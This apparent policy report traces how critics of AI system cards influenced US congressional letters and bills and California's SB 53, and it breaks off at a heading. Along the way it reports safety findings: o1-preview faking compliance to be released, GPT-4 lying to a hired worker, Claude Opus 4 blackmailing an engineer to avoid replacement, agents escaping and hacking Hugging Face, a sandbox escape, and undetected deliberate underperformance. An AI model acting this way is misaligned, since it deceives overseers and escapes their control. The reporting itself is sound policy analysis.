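| Developers decide which releases are major, sometimes without explanation | Objections to Google's "experimental" label | Probable link, but weaker |
| Disclosure can be inconsistent or insufficient | Complaints about short cards; a finding in California's SB 53 | No shown link |
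| Cards can lack standardisation | A university study of the same week | No shown link |
| Cards may leave out new information while the model is in use | Schatz's own questions of 2024 | No shown link |

Of the senators' complaints, the one about timing most likely came from outside critics. Reports of suicides give a senator no particular reason to ask whether a system card came out on launch day, but critics had been asking that since the spring. Nearly four months had passed since the British letter, which weakens the link, and the senators name no late card. But they were writing to Google, OpenAI and xAI, and critics had accused all three of publishing late or not at all.

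The senators' complaint about major and minor releases is more precise than anything the British signatories wrote. A developer that promises a card for every "significant" model can avoid writing one by deciding that a model is not significant. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked in a similar way. Critics objected to Google's freedom to pick the label, and the senators extended that objection to the whole industry. Still, "experimental" and "minor" are different labels, and a Senate aide could have noticed the problem independently while comparing companies' websites.

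The senators wrote that disclosure practices "can be inconsistent or insufficient". The closest earlier wording comes from California's legislature, which had complained in SB 53 in September, three months before, that developers' reporting was not always "consistent and sufficient". These are ordinary words, so the match may be chance. If it isn't, the criticism reached the senators through California's legislature, and any influence from watchdogs was indirect.

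Others shared the senators' concern about standardisation. A study by researchers at four universities, published on the Tuesday before the letters went out, found that transparency in the industry had declined since 2024 and that companies were "diverging greatly" in how open they were. Unless they saw the study early, four senators' offices had only two days to read it and agree on letters to eight companies, which is very little time. The senators could also draw on SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice as models for a common standard. Five of the eight companies had signed at least part of the Code by then.

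The last complaint, that cards go out of date, had no obvious precedent among the watchdogs, who mostly wrote about launches. It fits the concern about children much better, because companies had been adding protections for young users to chatbots already on the market, and a card written at launch would not describe these additions. The senators said they were "encouraged" by these overdue measures. Schatz had also raised the general point in 2024, when he asked OpenAI about monitoring after release and assessments of models already in use.

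None of these links is documented, because the senators name no source in the web text of the letter. A footnote in the formal copies could raise a link's grade. The British signatories had pressed Google hardest on which governments and outside testers had examined the model. The senators addressed this only by requesting a commitment to work with outside experts. Their complaints about the cards also omit the charge that a company's safeguards fall short of its own safety framework.

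The suicides and lawsuits were enough on their own to prompt the letter, but critics of system cards probably helped supply some of the complaints it lists.

### The senators' own bill

Nine months later, the same four senators sought to make disclosure mandatory. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor article, reported on 24 September that they were introducing a transparency bill. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce disclosure requirements for "certain AI companies". A news release from Britt, which Targeted News Service carried on 28 September, gives the bill's name as the AI Systems Transparency Act (ASTA).

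Giving the job to the FTC would make it riskier for a company to stay silent. The agency can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false statement in a system card could be a legal problem today, but a company that publishes no card avoids that risk. Under a disclosure law, failing to publish a card would itself be a violation, and companies would no longer have an incentive to say as little as possible.

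The bill continues the December letter, which came from the same four senators and covered the same subject. By September 2026 the senators also had other reasons to act, since OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July and House members had written to the company in August. The bill therefore has no shown link to outside critics of the cards beyond whatever they contributed to the letter.

### The House bill, and whether a system card would satisfy it

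Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, had introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) six months earlier, on 26 March 2026. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The bill would give the FTC a year after enactment to write the detailed rules, which would apply to companies 90 days later. The FTC would then have to review the rules every year.

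The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), covers a company if its model meets any one of four conditions:

- the model performs very well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, the economy, public health or similar interests, or someone could easily modify it to do so
- it has more than 10 million monthly users
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
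- its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning.

LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026), a summary on a bill-tracking site, describes the bill's targets as models with more than 10 million monthly users. That is too narrow, because a powerful model with few users would also qualify under the first or last condition. Fully open-source models are exempt.

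Section 2(a)(1)(D) directs the FTC to let companies comply with "some or all" of the Act by publishing the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The FTC would decide what information is necessary, so a company could not comply simply by calling a document a system card.

Many system cards would probably need new material to meet the bill's requirements. A company would have to disclose the sources, size and composition of its training data, how it governs that data, whether it collects more from users, and the computing power used to train and run the model. The bill covers safety in a clause on test performance, which would require the company to describe the precautions its model takes with risky questions. It names twelve areas, including medical advice, biological weapons, elections, hiring and information about children. The company could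 run these tests itself or use an auditor.

Set against the senators' December complaints, H.R. 8094 does fairly well:

- **Standardisation:** The FTC would specify a machine-readable format and display the information on a central website, so readers could compare companies directly.
- **Updating:** Companies would have to give the model's version and an overview of past edits, and the duties would last through "the lifecycle of the system".
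- **Minor releases:** The bill is less clear here. When a company builds one covered model on another, it would have to report any "significant change, retraining, or adaptation", but the FTC would have to work out what counts as significant.
- **Timing:** Companies would have to disclose "before commercial deployment".

The wording on timing leaves a loophole because the sponsors do not define "commercial deployment". A company in Google's position could argue that an experimental model it gives away free is not yet a commercial product. Unless the FTC closed the loophole in its rules, the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro could recur under federal law.

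H.R. 8094 would let companies withhold less than the Seoul commitments, which allow them to keep back sensitive commercial information. Companies could redact material to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, but the list does not include trade secrets. They would have to mark and briefly justify each redaction. A company that broke the rules would face the same penalties as for breaking other FTC rules against unfair or deceptive practices.

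H.R. 8094 would be less useful to readers who check cards against safety frameworks. The contents it lists do not include which danger thresholds a model has reached or whether a government institute tested it. The Midas Project and the British signatories were most interested in those two questions.

In *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), Representative Jacobs's office emphasizes biased decisions on loans and housing, and artists who cannot find out whether developers trained on their work. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Mental Health America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill.

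Work on H.R. 8094 appears to have begun before the disputes of 2025. A drafting mark on the first page, "118H6881", points to a bill from the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025. One clause lets the FTC adjust a threshold for "monthly output instances", but the bill no longer contains that threshold, so the clause is apparently left over from an earlier version. No link has been shown between H.R. 8094 and the critics of late or thin system cards.

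The developers had more direct access to the sponsors. Beyer told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, that the sponsors had "lots of conversations" with the makers of foundation models and tried to "minimize objections". That may explain the option to comply through a system card, which would spare companies that already publish cards from writing a second document. Watchdogs would also benefit, because they could keep reading the same documents and a federal agency could act on what they found.

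The sponsors introduced the bill shortly after the White House released a framework for overriding state AI laws, so a federal disclosure rule could replace state rules like California's. As of June, the bill's latest recorded action was its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Trahan, who wrote to OpenAI with Warren in 2024, has since joined the Republican Jay Obernolte in proposing independent audits as well as transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

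## What have witnesses told legislators about system cards?

On 17 September 2024 William Saunders, who had left OpenAI that February, told a US Senate subcommittee about a finding in a system card the company had published five days earlier. He did not name the card, and he repeated only some of OpenAI's caveats about the finding. Margaret Mitchell, a lead author of the 2019 paper that proposed model cards, testified beside him. In October 2026 a California committee held a hearing on how SB 53 was working, but legislators were mostly concerned with AI agents that had escaped their developers' control.

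The Senate hearing was titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) is a lightly edited record of it, published on the news site Tech Policy Press. None of the witnesses represented a developer. The other two witnesses were Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

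### What model cards were for

Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and wanted developers to think about whom a system might harm before they released it. But promotions and raises rewarded people for launching things, as she explained in *Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024). She and her colleagues therefore designed a document that a team could launch, so that careful work would earn credit.

A model card was meant to describe a model's purpose and how well it worked for people of different races, genders and ages. Mitchell gave the example of a cancer detector. If its worst error is to miss cancer in women, the developer should report how often it catches cancer in women, because a single accuracy score for everybody could hide the failure.

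System cards now give much more space to weapons, hacking and deception. Mitchell told the senators that a card should be clear to a general audience and detailed enough for a potential user to judge where the model is suitable. The 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 is detailed, but too long for most general readers to finish.

She asked Congress to require documentation for large deployed systems, including the developer's analysis of likely harms, in a form that auditors can check. Companies could show the sensitive parts to accredited outsiders under confidentiality agreements. She also suggested that lawmakers regulate what companies must demonstrate, such as equal performance across groups, instead of what they must do.

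Senator Alex Padilla asked Mitchell about a new agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would share their models with the US AI Safety Institute. Mitchell replied that large companies were "incentivized to report that the systems work well" without explaining when they do not, and that independent researchers could supply the missing detail. Toner also welcomed the agreement, but she expected much of the testing to happen in private, where outsiders would find it hard to judge.

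### From a card to a Senate hearing

OpenAI announced o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. In its *o1 system card*, the company rated both models "medium" for biological threats, the second of four levels in its Preparedness Framework and the highest at which it allowed itself to release a model.

In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) described the new system as "capable of helping experts in planning to reproduce a known biological threat". His spoken statement was almost identical. The table compares his description with OpenAI's summary of the result.

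| OpenAI's summary in the card | Saunders's prepared statement |
|---|---|
| The models can help experts with planning | Kept |
| The threat is a known one | Kept |
| The risk is limited, because such experts already know a great deal | Left out |
| The models do not enable non-experts, who lack laboratory skills | Left out |
| The result may be a "leading indicator" of later developments | Became "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk" |

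Saunders almost certainly took the finding from the card. His wording closely follows OpenAI's, and the company gave outside testers access to the o1 models from early August, about six months after he resigned. Although the subcommittee had invited him as an insider, he was an outside reader on this point.

His statement was accurate but easy to misunderstand. He had just warned that future AI might help create *novel* biological weapons, and a senator could easily have confused the two claims. The difference is very important, and Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons.

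Saunders later supplied part of the missing context. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, asked about departures from OpenAI, Saunders said the company was not ready for models rated "high" under its framework, meaning models that could start to help novices make biological weapons. An attentive listener could infer that o1 had not reached that level.

He did not discuss the evidence behind the rating, which is mixed. OpenAI had 44 biology experts make 5,575 comparisons between answers from AI models and answers from human experts. They preferred o1-preview's answer for accuracy 72 percent of the time. Six other experts worked with the model for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. But those results come from a version without the final safety training, and the released version consistently refused to answer some of the questions.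 When OpenAI gave the models a computer and asked them to do a lab assistant's tasks, such as ordering DNA, they were too unreliable to automate the work.

A sceptical reader could also have objected to OpenAI's claim that o1-preview and o1-mini "non-trivially" outperformed its older model, GPT-4o, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The card lists scores of 69.1 and 70 percent for the new models, against 66.7 percent for GPT-4o. After safety training, both new models also scored 66.7 percent.

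Safety training gave only weak protection. In one set of tests, automated attacks tried to make the models answer requests they had first refused, and o1-preview resisted only 44 percent of the time. This is consistent with Saunders's testimony to the senators that people could talk every current AI system out of its safeguards. OpenAI kept the medium rating for the released version as a precaution.

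The card contained better evidence for his main charge, that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor". The nonprofit METR received o1-preview on 3 September and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. OpenAI reported that METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities in that time. METR also believed its results understated what the models could do with a little more work.

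Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, read out an earlier statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing any new system, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She said one could accurately describe the company's work that way, but the real question was how much testing was enough and who decided. The METR dates would also have let Hawley ask whether six days was enough.

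Saunders also warned of systems that might "hide misbehavior until deployed". Apollo Research, another outside tester, had found a small example. Apollo gave o1-preview a goal and let it discover a file showing that its developers wanted something else. In one version of the test, the model learned that it would be released only if it went along with the developers. It sometimes did so and wrote in its reasoning that it could pursue its original goal after release. Apollo did not believe that o1-preview could cause a catastrophe this way, but acknowledged that current tests could not rule this out. Saunders mentioned neither METR's nor Apollo's results in his prepared statement.

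Saunders's biological claim had little visible effect. No senator asked about it in the first round of questions, which covered subjects including China, watermarks, election deepfakes and government hiring. He called for outside tests before and after release, with the results shared, and endorsed a regulatory framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted before he testified. Four senators mentioned biological weapons in a December 2025 letter to developers but named no source, so no link between the letter and his testimony has been shown.

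Findings of this kind did reach a legislator by another route. In a press release arguing for SB 53, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, quoted an expert group convened by California's governor, which had drawn directly on what the developers published. The group had written that the companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories", and Wiener's office added in brackets that this included OpenAI and Anthropic.

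### California's oversight hearing

The California State Assembly held its *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* in Sacramento on 27 October 2026. Unlike the Senate subcommittee in 2024, the legislators heard from company executives as well as experts. They asked about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents, according to Leathley (2026) in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

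The best-known case was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the incident, and that Wiener thought it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

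Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unacceptable to release such models to the public and accept the results. But OpenAI's agents had escaped during testing. SB 53 requires a transparency report only at deployment, so even an excellent one would come too late to warn anyone of such an accident. System cards can mention these accidents afterwards, as Anthropic's September card did.

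Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills for the next session. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

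Neither the hearing nor the bills have a shown link to outside critiques of system cards. The escaped agents are enough to explain both.

### Does quoting a card punish candour?

OpenAI ran the biological tests itself and published an uncomfortable result. Five days later, Saunders, a former employee, cited that result in the Senate to argue that the company could not be trusted to make these decisions alone. He could not have done so if OpenAI had skipped the tests or kept the result private. Companies that notice this may publish less, which would leave outsiders less informed about the risks.

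Harris's testimony gives some support to this worry. He said that when one technology company tries to be responsible, a less responsible rival fills the gap. In his example, Facebook began reducing the number of viral videos on its site in 2018 and lost ground to TikTok. He also said that at least two of the biggest companies tell a story about regulators in which a bear chases a group of people and will eat the slowest, so a company only has to be faster than one of the others. A company that thinks this way will disclose only slightly more than its worst competitor.

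The late cards for Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came some months after the hearing, are consistent with the objection, as is the decline in transparency that the university study found. But both are at least as consistent with ordinary commercial haste, and Harris was already complaining of growing secrecy in the industry before senators had heard much about system cards.

The o1 case is evidence against the objection, because OpenAI faced very few consequences for its candour. No senator pursued the finding in the first round of questions, and no letter or bill can be traced to it. Google, by contrast, published nothing for three weeks and received a letter from 63 parliamentarians. Campaigners can explain a missing document to a busy legislator much more easily than a table of biology scores.

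Witnesses can also reduce the penalty by quoting fairly. Saunders could have covered the limits he left out in two more sentences, and his written statement had room for them, since he attached the full text of an open letter by current and former AI company employees. Including the limits would barely have weakened his argument, because a capability that is limited today but likely to grow is still a good reason for outside testing.

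The most important reply is that the law can make disclosure compulsory, so that a company gains less by staying silent. Wiener argued that SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into "a level playing field". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency and safety frameworks for the most advanced models. Some employees seem to want such rules. Toner told the senators she had heard employees at several companies ask for outside guardrails to help them resist market pressure.

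A company that has to publish can still run fewer tests, choose easier ones or describe the results vaguely, and it cannot report a dangerous ability that it never looked for. This is why Saunders wanted outsiders to run tests and share the results, and why Mitchell wanted documentation that auditors could check. The wording of a law matters too. Harris said that in California he had seen industry lobbyists persuade legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which makes a requirement optional.

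In their 2026 system cards, Anthropic disclosed the sandbox incident and OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's undetected underperformance, which shows that both companies were still willing to publish findings that critics could use. But California already required a report by then, so these cards cannot show how candid the companies would have been if they had been free to publish nothing.

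## What does California's SB 53 require in a transparency report, and did outside critics shape it?

Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that releases one of the most powerful AI models has had to publish a transparency report no later than the release. A system card that contains the required information counts as one. The largest companies must also summarise which catastrophic risks they assessed, what they found and how much outside evaluators were involved. Critics had asked for much of this in the spring of 2025, but the bill's author credited a panel of experts and the companies' own promises. Only one of the critics' complaints, that system cards are uneven, appears in the committee's analysis and the bill's findings, and neither cites a source for it.

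### Who has to report, and when

As signed by the governor, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The count includes any fine-tuning or other training the developer adds later, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by building a new model on top of an old one. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

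Outsiders cannot easily check the computing threshold. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, whom the governor had asked for advice, warned that checking it may require monitoring the computers a developer uses. They also advised against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The legislature set a revenue threshold anyway, to spare smaller firms the heavier duties.

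A company must publish the report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The same deadline applies when it deploys an older model that it has "substantially modified". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore send an unreleased model to a tester such as METR without publishing a report.

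The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google DeepMind had asked for a definition under which a publicly accessible model counts as deployed, and California's comes close. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish a card on 25 March instead of 16 April. Google could have argued that the "primary purpose" of releasing the "experimental" version was to collect feedback, which is a kind of evaluation. That argument would be hard to win for a free public product, but the law's wording allows a company's lawyers to try it.

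The phrase "substantially modified" is vaguer. Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to need a new report. A company that calls an upgrade minor can then be held to the rule it published, though it wrote that rule itself.

### What goes in the report

Every frontier developer's transparency report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items requires the developer to describe its safety tests.

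Large developers must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their own framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps they took to follow the framework with this model.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

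SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that accumulates over many separate conversations. It would not cover the suicides that prompted four US senators to write to chatbot companies or the unequal error rates that Margaret Mitchell designed model cards to expose, so a card could omit both subjects and still comply.

The law also requires only summaries. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in their analysis for the 11 September 2025 hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks.

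SB 53 lets a system card serve as the transparency report, which saves companies work and lets critics keep reading a document they already know. But a long card can mix a few paragraphs that the law requires with hundreds that it doesn't, and the developer doesn't have to mark which are which.

### Reading a 2026 card against the list

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful test case. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so both lists apply.

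Most of the seven basic facts take a line each. The restrictions on use are the only substantive item for these models, because Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted customers.

The card's risk assessments cover the law's three kinds of catastrophe through weapons tests, a hacking chapter and an estimate of misalignment risk. Anthropic also assesses the automation of AI research, which the law does not list.

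Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 but not CB-2 and estimated the misalignment risk as "low." Both results are clear enough to satisfy SB 53's requirement for summaries. The statute does not specify how confident a company must be before it rules out a threshold.

Anthropic names METR as an outside evaluator, reports its opinion and describes the sandbox escape that another partner saw. This is more than SB 53 requires. A developer could disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in a single sentence, without names, dates or the evaluators' opinions.

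The last item covers the other steps taken under the framework, which here include Fable's biological safeguards and the vetting for Mythos. Readers could already compare these steps with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the law now requires both the report and the framework.

Anthropic's card meets the law's requirements and goes well beyond them. The chapter on the model's welfare and the forty pages of capability scores are voluntary. A company could probably cover all four additional items in a few pages, so Anthropic's compliance is weak evidence that the law improved its card.

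### Misleading statements, frameworks and redactions

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to transparency reports, so it should also cover launch posts and interviews. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption probably protects a company that sincerely misjudges difficult test results, but it doesn't protect one that hides them.

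Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, when they use outside assessors and how they protect a model from theft. They must review the framework at least once a year. The first alleged breach of the law involved the framework requirement and concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

The duty makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. Because a precise framework is easier to violate than a vague one, lawyers have a reason to make it vaguer. A company can also change its framework and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so outsiders could spend up to a month checking a system card against rules that no longer apply.

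Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. These rules are stricter than the Seoul commitments, which let companies withhold sensitive information without explaining each omission. But large developers have to publish only summaries, so they can leave out an awkward detail without formally redacting it or explaining why.

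### Incidents and penalties

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send in reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers.

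Most of the incidents on the law's list involve death, injury or harm that meets the law's definition of catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the deception. These limits are probably why OpenAI's agents could hack Hugging Face in July 2026 without triggering the law. The sandbox escape in Anthropic's card, which the company rated low severity, is unlikely to qualify either.

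When a company files a report, outsiders can't get it through a public-records request. From January 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an annual summary with the details anonymised. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and these are confidential too. The system card remains the main source for anyone outside the government.

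The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that breaks the law by publishing nothing.

### From a veto to a signature

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down, and independent audits. It would also have created a state board to oversee the rules and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat offences.

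Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading, and asked three scholars to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

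The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025. It took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the state should let them design their own safety practices and require them to disclose what they do and find. Independent people should then check the claims.

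The experts based the second half of this on history. Tobacco companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Oil companies had done much the same with climate forecasts. The experts did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient".

They also explained that disclosures should often go to the public, not just to officials, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to spot harm from a technology, especially when governments have few resources. They therefore intended watchdogs to be among the readers.

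Senator Scott Wiener's bill had so far protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. On 9 July he added the transparency rules. According to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), the amendments drew on the working group's recommendations and turned the companies' voluntary agreements, including the Seoul commitments, into law. Further amendments on 5 September finalized the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

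### Did legislators hear about late or thin cards?

Bommasani and colleagues read system cards closely, but mainly for evidence of danger. They quoted OpenAI's warning, in its card for o3 and o4-mini, that the models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats. They also quoted Anthropic's cards on the need for stronger safeguards, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the company reported that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for hacking.

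Critics had spent the spring attacking that Google card for being late and short, but neither the experts' survey of risks nor their chapter on transparency mentions the complaint.

A complaint about Google may have reached the group anyway, through public comments. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, a week before Google released the model, and then received more than 60 comments. Some commenters raised the companies' "adherence" to voluntary commitments. A complaint about Google would fit there, but the group did not name the commenters or describe what each one wrote. Other commenters cited system cards in the industry's defence, as a sign that AI companies were more open than tobacco companies had been.

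The governor's expert report cited outside criticism of thin disclosure, relying on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics scored 14 developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47 percent on risks, 31 percent on safeguards and 15 percent on the effects of models in use. The link between these academics and the report is documented and unusually direct, because Rishi Bommasani, who led the index, was one of the report's two lead writers.

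The experts' advice on outside testing came closest to the watchdogs' complaints. The experts wanted companies to disclose how long evaluators had a model, how deeply they could examine it, whether the company paid them and whether it limited what they could publish. As a recent example of why this mattered, they cited a test of OpenAI's o3 by the research group Epoch. This advice became the statute's requirement to summarise the "extent" of outside involvement.

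The clearest complaint about cards is in the committee's analysis. Its staff wrote that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which can make some models look safer than others only because their developers reported less. The legislature made a similar complaint about inconsistent reporting in the bill's findings. Critics had been objecting to short and uneven cards for months and probably influenced both texts, though neither names a source.

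No link has been shown between complaints about late system cards and SB 53's deadline, even though the deadline is the part of the law that best fits the critics' case. The committee treated publishing a card at release as developers' typical practice, and Wiener said he was writing existing commitments into law. Those reasons are enough to explain the deadline even if no one had complained about Google.

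Staff also cited system cards directly as evidence that models might evade human control. In OpenAI's GPT-4 card, the model told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. These were the developers' own findings, and the analysis credits no critic with bringing them to legislators.

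The watchdogs The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch (a website that tracked companies' safety practices) are on the committee's list of dozens of registered supporters. The list doesn't record their arguments, so it can't raise the grade. The bill's three sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The committee quoted one supporter, Anthropic, at length. The company argued that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and would stop competition from pushing them to disclose less.

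### What lobbying removed

The committee recorded that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The main cuts were:

- independent audits of compliance, which would have started in 2030
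- a revenue line of $100 million, which became $500 million
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, which became $1 million
- the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers; the state's technology department now only advises the legislature
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models used inside the company, now confidential summaries
- protection for contractors who blow the whistle, which had covered outside testers
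- some categories of incident, which now count only if they cause actual harm.

Legislators also added the good-faith exemption to the ban on misleading statements. San Francisco Public Press reported that last-minute changes removed powerful provisions that the bill's sponsors had originally proposed. KQED made the same point when Newsom signed the bill, with the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

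The final law leaves out two of the changes the business groups requested: at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and permission to withhold confidential information without justifying each redaction. The groups also complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, but the fine depends on how severe the violation is, so it should be much smaller for a minor error.

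Losing the audits weakened SB 53 the most. "Trust but verify" requires someone to verify, and the law leaves that mostly to whistleblowers inside the companies and readers outside them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without outside verification the state might enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases. That seems right, because the attorney general can't easily sue over a misleading test result if nobody outside the company has seen the test.

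Ziosi and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Cuéllar and several others who worked on the governor's report, wrote in *Trust but Verify* in November that California would need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. Wiener had a practical reason to accept the cuts in 2025, since the governor had already vetoed a stronger bill. It is impossible to know whether Newsom would have signed a bill that kept the audits.

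### Which complaints does the law answer?

| Critics' complaint | What SB 53 does about it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No card | Requires a report for every new frontier model | Models below the computing threshold; no fine for smaller developers |
| Late card | Sets the release as the deadline | Releases made mainly for "evaluation" |
| Little on outside testing | Makes large developers summarise how far outsiders were involved | Names, dates, access and opinions |
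| Safeguards that don't match the framework | Makes it illegal to depart from the framework | The company writes the framework |
| Reassuring publicity, worrying findings | Bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Other subjects; claims made in good faith |
| Companies choose which releases are major | Makes large developers publish how they decide | The company writes the rule |
| Cards are hard to compare | Lists the topics to cover | No common tests or format |
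| Cards go out of date | Requires a new report after a substantial change | New findings about an unchanged model |

SB 53 best addresses complaints about late or missing reports, because it sets a deadline of release day and anyone can check whether a company met it. It does much less about the quality of the reports. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment with them.

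The British signatories also asked for the names of the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, but SB 53 does not explicitly require them. The law requires less here than the Seoul commitments, which mention governments specifically. A company could argue that a line like Google's, about unnamed "third-party external testers", is enough to comply.

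## Can a watchdog's reading of a system card become a case under California law?

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework called for. The group based its accusation on two publicly available documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and he has since sued OpenAI over a separate matter, its agents' hacking in July. But in August, 29 members of the U.S. House of Representatives raised the group's argument with OpenAI as question 22 of a letter.

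### What OpenAI had written

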